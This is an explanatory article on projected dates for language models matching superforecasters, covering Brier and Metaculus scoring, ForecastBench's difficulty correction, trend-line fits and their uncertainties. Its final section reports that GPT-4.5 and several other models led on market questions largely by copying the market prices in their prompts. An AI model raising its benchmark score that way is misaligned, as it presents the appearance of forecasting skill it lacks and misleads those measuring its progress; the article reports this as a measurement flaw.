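# Projected dates for language models matching superforecasters

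## What it means to match superforecasters, and how a date is projected

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts about world events such as elections, wars and price movements. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can make the same kinds of forecasts. Since 2024, researchers have compared the two groups' scores and extended the trend in the models' accuracy to estimate when they will match superforecasters. The estimate is usually a month and year with an interval around it. It depends heavily on whom the models have to match and what counts as matching.

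Most of the data come from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives language models new questions every two weeks and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which automated forecasters ("bots") compete with one another and with a paid human team.

### Superforecasters and Pro forecasters

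The word "superforecaster" comes from a series of forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments, and five university teams competed. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could revise their answers until a question closed. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams of 12 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

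Any large group of forecasters has a top 2%, even if everyone is guessing. If the 60 superforecasters had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second, but they did not. In their first week on a question, they averaged 0.25 on the project's error score, where lower is better, while the other groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.46. By the last week, the superforecasters averaged 0.07 and the other groups 0.16 to 0.26. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate year after year.

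Selection does not explain all of this, because the 60 also had each other as teammates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that the project partly found and partly created its superforecasters. A superforecaster who answers a benchmark questionnaire alone therefore works without the teammates who contributed to that record.

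Metaculus's Pro forecasters are the nearest equivalent to superforecasters, but Metaculus selects them separately, for an excellent record on its own platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. It then hires them out to clients that, it says, include the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Commentators often treat the two groups as one. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, calls the Pros top professional superforecasters. The Pros may well be as good as superforecasters, but the projected dates for matching Pros on Metaculus and for matching superforecasters on ForecastBench involve different people and different questions.

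### How to score a probability

ForecastBench uses the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score on one question is (f − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over questions. Suppose someone forecasts 70%. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Zero is perfect, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project used an older version that adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so its numbers for yes-or-no questions are twice as large.)

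Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when honesty gives the best expected score, as it does here. But squared probabilities are hard to interpret intuitively, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%.

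Metaculus works with logarithms. Its peer score measures how much better a forecaster's log score is than the log scores of everyone else on the same question, so that zero means average. The head-to-head score is the same thing with only two sides. When the answer turns out to be Yes, Metaculus computes it as

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability).

Suppose the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the Pros gave it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities they gave to No, 40% and 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about +69. Because the Pros were more confident, they gain less if they are right than they lose if they are wrong. An average score of −10 over a tournament means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 0.9 times the probability that the Pros gave it.

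Head-to-head averages are noisy because logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident misses. A bot that forecasts 1% when the Pros forecast 10% loses 230 points if the event happens, which lowers its average over 99 questions by more than two points.

Peer and head-to-head scores compare people on identical questions, but a Brier score can look good just because the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and current models answer others, so the benchmark's operators correct each Brier score for how difficult its questions were.

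### One model against a panel

The human score in these comparisons usually combines several people's forecasts. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters, collected about eight forecasts per question, and scored the median. Such a median is usually more accurate than the individual forecasters.

An example with two people and a mean shows why. One person says 50%, the other says 90%, and the mean is 70%. If the event happens, the two individuals score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while the 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.25 and 0.81, an average of 0.53, while the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast is 0.04 better than the average member's score either way, and under the Brier score it can never be worse, because one person's error towards Yes offsets another's error towards No. The median lacks this guarantee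 on any single question, but wild guesses barely affect it, and over many questions it also tends to beat the average member.

A pooled forecast does not always beat the best forecaster in the group, but it doesn't require knowing in advance who that will be. In practice, few individuals match it. The running median of all forecasters on Metaculus has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

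A model that matches a panel's median forecast is probably already more accurate than most of the individuals on the panel. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results made this objection, and asked for a comparison of one model with one superforecaster, or of a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. Metaculus's tournaments do the latter, comparing the pooled forecast of ten bots with that of ten Pros.

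*Not So Fast* (July 2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues that ForecastBench's panel worked largely alone and barely updated its forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally debate a question and revise. That is somewhat overstated, since Karger and colleagues let the panel see one another's forecasts and discuss them for about half of a nine-day exercise. Still, the panel had far less collaboration and time to revise than the original tournaments, which had standing teams and months of revision. The panel is harder to beat than a lone superforecaster and probably easier to beat than a team of superforecasters working together as they normally do.

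### Base models and scaffolded systems

The language model's setup also has to be specified. A base model is a language model that gets one standard prompt, with no purpose-built forecasting system around it, but the setup still varies. ForecastBench gives its base models no news. Metaculus runs a news search, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks the model five times and combines the answers.

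A scaffolded system puts the model inside a larger program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system built by Cassi AI, which led the benchmark at the time. The program breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

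ForecastBench has two leaderboards, Baseline and Tournament. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the Baseline leaderboard admits only models without tools, fine-tuning or scaffolding, to isolate what the models themselves can do. The Tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, and models on it also receive the market's forecast for questions taken from prediction markets.

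*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that adding a scaffold to a model is equivalent to nine months of progress. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, while leading base models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the lead equals between just under six months and about a year of progress, so nine months is a rough midpoint. A projected date for AI matching the best humans can shift by that much depending on whether the forecaster had a plain model or a scaffolded one in mind.

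### Three finish lines

People use "parity" for three different events:

- **Crossing.** The model's average score reaches the human average, whatever the margin of error.
- **No significant difference.** A statistical test cannot rule out that the two sides are equally accurate.
- **Significantly better.** The test does rule out equality, and the model is ahead.

A small test makes "no significant difference" an easy standard to meet. In the last quarter of 2024, the bot team at Metaculus averaged −8.9 against the Pros, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1. The interval includes zero, so by that standard the bots had already matched the Pros. *AI forecasting in 2026* nonetheless counts the season as a Pro win, and the Pros clearly won the next two seasons.

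The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with few enough questions, almost any two forecasters would show "no significant difference". The same average gap and scatter over four times as many questions would give an interval from about −13.9 to −4, a clear defeat. With a quarter as many questions, the interval would run from about −29 to 11, and even a gap twice the size would count as a match.

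When a later season also ended without a significant gap, Metaculus warned that the result "should not be confused with a tie". To show a tie, a researcher must choose a margin too small to matter, then collect enough questions that the whole uncertainty interval around the gap fits inside it. Small samples are common in these comparisons. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted only 57 resolved questions behind the superforecasters' score on the market half of ForecastBench.

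A steadily improving model will normally become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters first, then cross their score, and only later beat them by a significant margin. The trend-line projections give dates for the crossing. The Forecasting Research Institute used the first, easier standard when it announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Such an announcement can come well before a projected crossing without proving the projection wrong.

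### From a set of scores to a date

To project a date, researchers plot each model's score against its release date, usually keeping only the models that were the best of their time, and fit a straight line. They add the superforecasters' score to the same chart as a horizontal line. The projected parity date is where the two lines cross.

The time until parity is the gap between the fitted line and the human score, divided by the line's yearly improvement. In an invented example, if the fitted line is at a Brier score of 0.14 in January 2023 and falls by 0.02 a year, and the humans score 0.08, the gap is 0.06. Closing it takes 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 years, so the parity date is January 2026.

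That division makes the date sensitive to errors in the slope. If the true improvement is 0.015 a year, the wait is four years and the date moves to January 2027. If it is 0.025, the wait is 2.4 years and the date is May 2025. An error of the same size in the slope can therefore delay the date by twelve months or bring it forward by about seven, which is why the intervals around these dates often extend further into the future than towards the present. The date also depends on the human panel's score, which is itself an estimate from a limited number of questions. Setting that score at 0.075 instead of 0.08 adds three months.

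To get an interval, researchers commonly use the bootstrap. In its simplest form they draw a new sample from the plotted models at random, allowing repeats, refit the line and note the new crossing date. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the dates is the interval. (Resampling questions instead of models gives an interval for a score, which is how Dominus tested ForecastBench's entries.)

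Kučinskas and colleagues caution that their interval for the projected date reflects only the uncertainty in fitting a line to a small number of models over roughly two years, not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. There is also no natural scale on which progress should be linear. A straight line in Brier scores becomes a curve in the Brier Index, and when they switched scales, the projected date moved by two months even though the forecasts and the ranking stayed the same.

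Drawing the human line as horizontal also assumes that human accuracy stays fixed, but forecasters can use language models too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. If superforecasters gained even a fraction of that, their line would be lower than the one on the chart, and the models would reach it later.

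## The first projections: computing power, chatbot ratings and an independent estimate, 2024 to mid-2025

The first projections of when language models would match superforecasters used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced. The projected dates ranged from early 2025 to 2034, even though nearly all the projections relied on the same set of human forecasts.

### The 2024 comparison

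Karger and colleagues collected those forecasts in July 2024, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the final version of their study in 2025. Alongside the 39 superforecasters, they recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants. Both groups drew on the same 200 questions, and each person started with 20. The public earned $10 for a one-hour survey, while the superforecasters got at least $1,000 for their nine days. An average of 49 members of the public answered each question. Far fewer superforecasters did, with as few as three forecasts on some questions.

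The team also tested 17 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under several prompts. In the simplest prompt, the team asked only for a probability. In a "scratchpad" prompt, they asked the model to restate the question, then list and rate the reasons for No and for Yes, before giving a number. Some versions included news articles, and some the current crowd forecast from the platform that hosted the question.

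The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, the public's had 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. Claude got that score with the scratchpad and the crowd forecast. It scored 0.136 without the crowd forecast, and slightly worse than its best (0.127) when news was added to both. The 0.122 score is the fairer one to compare with the public's, because the public apparently saw the crowd forecast too: it appears on a sample page from their survey. The best model of mid-2024 was therefore about as accurate as the median forecast of a few dozen ordinary people with similar information.

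The difference between the superforecasters and Claude is highly significant (p < 0.001), even though their 95% intervals overlap (0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude). This is possible because everyone answered the same questions. A hard question raises both forecasters' errors, and subtracting one error from the other cancels that shared variation. The test assumes that questions are independent, but a single fall in share prices can settle several stock questions at once, so the true p-value is probably somewhat larger. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' lead, because Claude beat their median on only 31% of questions.

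Some market questions were still open when the team computed the scores, so it used the platform's latest crowd forecast in place of the outcome. The team also asked the models about pairs of events, such as whether both, one or neither would happen, but the projections left these out. The humans never saw the pairs, so the team worked out their answers by treating the two events as independent, which puts the humans at a disadvantage. Even so, with pairs included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model 0.130, a gap twice as wide as on single questions.

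### Accuracy against ratings and computing power

Karger and colleagues fitted one straight line relating the models' Brier scores to their Chatbot Arena ratings, and another relating the scores to the computing power used in training. They did not plot accuracy against release dates.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead should take about 64% of the points. The fitted line is

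Brier score = 0.506 − 0.000298 × Arena rating,

so a model rated 100 points higher tended to have a Brier score 0.03 lower. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its line is

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln(training compute).

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute improves the predicted score by the same amount, about 0.028.

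To find where a line meets the superforecasters, set the Brier score to 0.096 and solve. For compute, the logarithm comes to (0.844 − 0.096) / 0.01213 = 61.7, which is about 6.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The study's text gives 6.49 × 10²⁶. For ratings, the equation gives 1376 and the text gives 1406. The mismatch seems to come from the captions, which carry the same equations as an earlier version of the paper, while the scores in the text changed as more questions resolved:

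| | Earlier version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score | 0.092 | 0.096 |
| Best model's Brier score | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| Arena rating at the crossing (95% interval) | 1398 (1335 to 1581) | 1406 (1346 to 1633) |
| Training compute at the crossing (95% interval) | about 1 × 10²⁷ (7.08 × 10²⁶ to 3.64 × 10³⁰) | 6.49 × 10²⁶ (9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸) |
| p-value of the compute trend | 0.06 | 0.046 |

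The upper end of the compute interval in the conference version is almost 900 times the lower end. The earlier interval was even wider, but the revised central estimate still falls below the earlier interval's lower end. The estimate moved this far because of more resolved questions and a longer forecast horizon, with no new models, so even these wide intervals understated its uncertainty.

One problem is that the lines are based on few models. The study doesn't report how many points each line used, but the correlations and p-values imply all 17 models for the rating line and only nine for the compute line. Neither line fits closely, as ratings and compute each account for a little under half of the variation in accuracy. If the superforecasters' true score were 0.086 instead of 0.096, a model would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match it.

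### From a level to a date

Neither line gives a date. Turning "models will match superforecasters at 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations" into a date requires a second forecast of when someone will train a model with that much computation, and the errors in the two forecasts compound.

*Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a mid-2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, supplied the second forecast for compute. Its author used data from the research group Epoch AI, in which the compute of the largest models grew 4.9-fold a year. The largest at the time was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The waiting time to any higher level is

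years = ln(target / 4.6 × 10²⁶) / ln(4.9).

Grok 3 had already passed the lower end of the interval. At the assumed growth rate, compute would reach the central estimate in about two and a half months, in early May 2025, and the upper end, 8.65 × 10²⁸, in 3.3 years, in June 2028. If compute only tripled each year, the date for the upper end would move to late 2029.

No such calculation is needed for the ratings, because models soon reached the projected level. Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* reports that an early version of Grok 3 was the first model to score 1,400, and that the previous leader had 1385, already well inside the study's interval. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5* on 25 March 2025, and the model went straight to first place. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* puts its rating at 1437 and lists an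 updated GPT-4o at exactly 1406. Models had therefore reached the rating chart's projected level a month before Karger and colleagues presented their two charts at ICLR in late April, under the heading "When could AI achieve superforecaster-level capabilities?"

Models did not match superforecasters when they passed the rating threshold, or for some time afterwards. In the first quarter of 2025, bots lost clearly to Metaculus's Pro forecasters. In October, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101, still behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute did not announce that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters until July 2026, about 16 months after models passed the threshold. Those systems could use tools and scaffolding, which the 2024 models mostly lacked, so the projection was probably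 even less accurate for models without them.

The rating line's interval runs up to 1633, but it is so wide that almost any result would fit it. On the fitted line, the difference between ratings of 1346 and 1633 corresponds to 0.086 Brier points, nearly the superforecasters' entire score. Arena ratings and forecasting accuracy probably rose together among the models of 2023 and 2024, then stopped rising together. People vote for answers they like, and a developer can make answers more likeable without making the probabilities in them more accurate.

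The compute projection is harder to check because compute figures for leading models are often outside estimates. Grok 3 fell 29% short of the central estimate, and it's unclear which model passed it first. If compute kept growing 4.9-fold a year, some model should have passed it by mid-2025, well before models caught up with superforecasters. By July 2026 the same trend would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷, more than six times the central estimate but still well inside the interval. The central estimate was therefore probably too low, and the interval held mainly because it was so wide. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, which grew a great deal with "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. A line fitted to earlier models could not account for that growth.

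### An independent estimate in mid-2025

*Forecasting AI Forecasting* also fitted a line to model scores by release date. It used each model's score under its best prompt on the ForecastBench leaderboard of 8 June 2025, and included only models that set a new record. With all questions counted, the line reached the superforecasters' score on 19 December 2028. With only resolved questions counted, which leaves out those where the crowd forecast stood in for the outcome, the date was 5 May 2034.

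The two dates are more than five years apart because each line was fitted to only three points. A line can fit any two points exactly, so three points give only one point's worth of information about how far off the line might be. A textbook 95% interval for a slope fitted to three points extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two for a large sample. The author expected the projections to be "wildly off", and they were very sensitive to newer data. Four months later, with newer models on the leaderboard, Bastani and colleagues' release-date trend gave a date of late 2026.

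ForecastBench had not yet scored the newest models, so the author looked at how they were doing in Metaculus's tournaments. Among Metaculus's own bots in the first quarter of 2025, those running newer models generally did better, and the o1 bot came first in the whole tournament. In partial results from the next quarter, as of 17 June, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were ahead of older models.

To connect the two sources, the author compared the two models that appeared in both:

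| | Brier score on resolved ForecastBench questions | Total peer score on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.151 | −2235.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.146 | −759.5 |

A difference of only 0.005 in Brier score corresponded to almost 1,500 points on Metaculus. If that ratio held, even o1's lead of several thousand points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would mean only a small improvement on ForecastBench, and the author guessed that o1 would score only slightly better than the public median, if at all. The author acknowledged that two models are too few to establish a conversion rate, but the guess was still a useful caution against taking o1's tournament win as a sign that models would match superforecasters next.

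The author's final estimate, a personal judgment, had the best bots reaching superforecaster level by a median date of mid-2026, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2030. The author acknowledged that the post's data pointed to later dates, but expected more money and attention to produce better scaffolding. The author also expected AI to begin automating AI research, and therefore considered slow trends running out to 2034 implausible.

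When the post first appeared, Metaculus had not yet released the bots' first-quarter result against the Pros. The post cited head-to-head scores of −11.3 and −8.6 for the previous two quarters and called the change an improvement. (*AI forecasting in 2026* gives the second figure as −8.9.) Metaculus then released the new score, −17.7, the worst so far. The author added a note giving the score and saying it was lower than before, and did not change the mid-2026 median.

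That was defensible, because the new score's 95% interval, −28.3 to −7.0, overlaps widely with those of the earlier quarters, so the score was weak evidence that bots had got worse relative to the Pros. By the same reasoning, the earlier "improvement" of 2.7 points was no evidence of progress. The result was a bigger problem for the author's argument about scaffolding. A reader replied with Metaculus's conclusion from the quarter, that the underlying model mattered most and that extra prompting and infrastructure brought only marginal gains.

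The median date was very close to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of July 2026. The match is less exact than it looks because the post never defined "superforecaster level", and the Institute used the easiest standard against a panel it had last surveyed in 2024. The author also chose the median by overruling the fitted lines, so its accuracy is better evidence for the author's judgment than for any of the trends in the post.

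## The ForecastBench trend line and its late-2026 date

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that language models would match the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Their data ran from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which scored 0.131, to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which scored 0.101. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year.

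The gap of 0.020 between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score was 68% of the way from there to a perfect 0, and GPT-4.5's was 60%. The public's median forecast had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

All these scores include ForecastBench's correction for question difficulty. The projection depends heavily on this correction because GPT-4.5 has answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

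### Comparing answers to different questions

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives the correction as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

The last term is the same for everyone. It only puts the result back on a familiar scale.

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's price, so on these questions the leaderboard ranks forecasters by how much they beat the market or lose to it. If the price implies an 80% chance and the event happens, the difficulty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, which is 0.03 better than the market, and one who said 70% has a score of 0.09, which is 0.05 worse.

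The superforecasters' own market score is a real example. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Dominus calculated that their raw Brier score on these was 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. The average difficulty of all market questions on the benchmark was then 0.077, and subtracting 0.017 gives an adjusted score of 0.060. The correction improved their score because their questions had been harder than average.

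Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from every forecaster's scores on them, using a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, then finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. This allows comparisons between two forecasters who answered none of the same questions, provided that other forecasters link them through shared questions.

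Here is an invented case with one link:

| | Questions from 2024 | Questions from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Newer model | | 0.11 |

Adjusted for question difficulty, the newer model is about 0.03 behind the superforecasters, though their raw scores are almost level. The older model did 0.02 better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were 0.02 easier. The newer model would then have scored about 0.13 on the 2024 questions.

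This reasoning fails if the older model's skill changed between the two rounds. A base model without news knows nothing about events after its training data ends, so it probably gets worse at forecasting current events over time. The 2025 questions would then look harder than they were, which would inflate the newer model's score. According to Dominus, ForecastBench drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This reduces the problem, but it also means that the latest systems are now compared with the 2024 superforecasters through several generations of models, and each comparison can add error. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison "grows less reliable over time".

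The correction still makes the rankings much more accurate. In the Institute's simulations, as Dominus reports them, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Dominus also checked the market half against real forecasts. Subtracting the market's full error is fair only if forecasters' errors rise as much as the market's on harder questions. When the market's error goes up by 0.1, the average forecaster's goes up by only about 0.067, so people and models with harder questions get too much credit. This does not seem to have favoured the superforecasters, since their score improved by 0.0006 when Dominus reweighted for their particular mix of questions.

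### Which models are on the line

Most of the October 2025 figures come from the Tournament leaderboard, which Bastani and colleagues were just then opening to the public. Scaffolded systems from outside teams later took over the top of that leaderboard, but the projection used base models that Bastani and colleagues had run themselves. The prompts included the market's forecast or, on dataset questions, the current value of the series. The November 2026 date therefore applied to base models with access to a market price, not to AI forecasting systems in general.

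New models also reach the leaderboard late. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the schedule in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Every two weeks, ForecastBench draws 500 questions, half of each type, ten days before forecasts are due. It publishes them at the start of the due date, and teams must submit by the end of that day. The first answers come in after 14 days, and a model joins the Tournament leaderboard after 50 days.

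ForecastBench waits 50 days after a model's first forecasts before adding it to the leaderboard, because scores based on fewer days are unreliable. The trend line therefore always lacks the newest models. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, made its first ForecastBench forecasts on 31 August and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October, too late for the projection. On the same schedule, if a model released in November 2026 matched the superforecasters exactly when projected, it would probably not appear on the leaderboard until January 2027.

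After 50 days, only short-range questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's questions run from a week to ten years ahead, but the resolved ones are mostly short-range and mostly dataset questions. Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench would therefore be weak evidence about long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which cites the November date, calls it an open question whether accuracy on the benchmark would extend to something as distant and loosely defined as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

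Only the leading models count towards the trend. The overall, dataset and market trends probably use different models, because the leader depends on the type of question. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions.

### Why the date was not mid-2026

A line that reaches 0.081 in November 2026 and improves by 0.016 a year must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025, 21 months earlier:

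0.081 + 0.016 × 21/12 = 0.109.

GPT-4.5 came out that month and scored 0.101, which is 0.008 better than the line. GPT-4 was also better than the line, scoring 0.131 against the 0.140 that the same calculation gives for March 2023.

A straight line between those two models improves by 0.030 points in 23 months, or 0.0157 a year, which is almost exactly the published slope. But that line starts from a better level than the published one. At that pace, closing GPT-4.5's gap of 0.020 takes about 15 months, so parity would come around June 2026, five months before the published date.

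The difference must come from other models in the fit. A fitted line passes through the middle of its points, so if GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were both better than the line, some of the others were worse. The fit probably included the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score in the next update was 0.032 behind the superforecasters, while a line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would put a model of that date only 0.025 behind. The published line gives 0.033, so Claude was almost exactly on it.

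Both methods are defensible. Starting from the best model makes sense if its score reliably reflects the field's current level, but the top score among many models is usually partly luck. Fitting a line through all the leading models reduces the effect of that luck, but the line is slower to reflect a real jump in performance.

The next results matched the published line. In a January 2026 update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that the best AI entries were now two outside submissions: a preview of Grok 4.20, which xAI had run in October 2025, and Cassi AI's system. Both were 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The published line implies that same gap for October 2025, while the line through GPT-4.5 implies a gap of about 0.010.

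This was not quite a clean test, because the trend was fitted to models with simple prompts and the winning entries were no longer base models. xAI gave Grok web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's pipeline used o3 and GPT-5. Both entries beat the plain runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so base models were more than 0.017 behind, and progress had kept to the trend only with the help of tools and repeated forecasts.

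### The dates for each type of question

Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines to dataset questions and market questions. The brackets in the table hold 95% intervals.

| Projection | All questions | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) |
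| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |

The overall date is later than both the dataset and market dates, even though the overall score is the plain average of the dataset and market scores. A model that matches the superforecasters on both types of question also matches them overall, so if all three fits used the same models, the overall date would have to fall between the other two. The October slopes were 0.020 a year for dataset questions and 0.015 for market questions, and averaging those two lines gives a crossing around the beginning of May 2026.

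This is possible because the best model on dataset questions need not be the best on market questions. Suppose one model matches the superforecasters on dataset questions but is 0.03 behind on market questions, and another model is the reverse. A model has then reached parity on each type of question, but both models are still 0.015 behind overall. Similarly, the overall leader on ForecastBench scores worse than a combination of the best results on each half.

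This explains the direction of the difference but probably not all of it. In February 2025, the October lines for market and dataset questions were about 0.016 and 0.027 short of the superforecasters, an average of just over 0.021. GPT-4.5 alone was 0.020 short overall, about as good as the average of those two lines, while the overall trend line was 0.028 short. The rest of the delay must come from the weaker models that pulled the overall line above GPT-4.5's score.

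The overall date is when a single system is projected to match superforecasters across the whole benchmark. The dataset and market dates apply to whichever model is best on each type of question.

The market date was the least certain of the three. Its October interval covered almost four years and began seven months before the projection was published, so the fit could not rule out that models had already caught up. By January the central estimate had moved five months later, while the dataset date had not changed.

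By March 2026, the same straight-line method, applied to Brier scores, put the overall date at March 2027, four months later than before, with an interval from February 2026 to January 2028. Grok 4.20 and Cassi were still the best entries that Kučinskas and colleagues listed, and the gap was still 0.017, so the delay came from a change in the fitted line.

### The superforecasters' score also moved

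The superforecasters' score rose from 0.081 in October to 0.085 in January and 0.086 in March, although nobody asked them for new forecasts in that time. The January figure is inferred from the best systems' score of 0.102, which was 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The March figure was reported by Kučinskas and colleagues.

A likely cause is the last term in the difficulty correction, the average difficulty of all questions. It changes whenever new questions resolve, and it shifts every score by the same amount. Between January and March, the scores of the superforecasters and the best systems both got worse by 0.001, which fits this explanation. Some of the October-to-January change could have come from late-resolving questions in the 2024 set, or from new estimates of how hard the dataset questions were.

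The difficulty of the questions can change Brier scores substantially. Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' April 2026 market score to a Brier score of about 0.039. By August it was 0.060. Dominus attributed the change to a harder pool of questions, because the superforecasters' edge over the market had stayed at 0.017.

Scores from different updates therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same chart. The best system in January scored 0.102, slightly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October, but the gap to the superforecasters narrowed from 0.020 to 0.017. A shift that affects everyone's score equally doesn't change the parity date, at least while the trend is in Brier scores. It does change gaps on the Brier Index, because taking a square root compresses differences between larger numbers.

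The human score is uncertain even at a fixed moment, which is a bigger problem for the projected date. The leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, gives the superforecasters an overall Brier Index of 70.9, with a 95% interval from 69.2 to 72.7. In Brier scores, that interval is roughly 0.075 to 0.095, or about 0.010 in each direction. At 0.016 points a year, an error of 0.010 moves the parity date by seven or eight months, and the published intervals around the dates don't include this uncertainty.

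### Copied market prices

The October 2025 market trend has a more basic flaw, which Bastani and colleagues reported themselves. They were surprised that GPT-4.5 led on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. It led because it had largely copied the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and a median difference from them of half a percentage point. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Several other models did much the same.

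Prediction markets are accurate, so a model can score well by copying their prices. A model that learns to do this improves its score without getting any better at forecasting. Copying may account for part of the measured progress of 0.015 a year on market questions.

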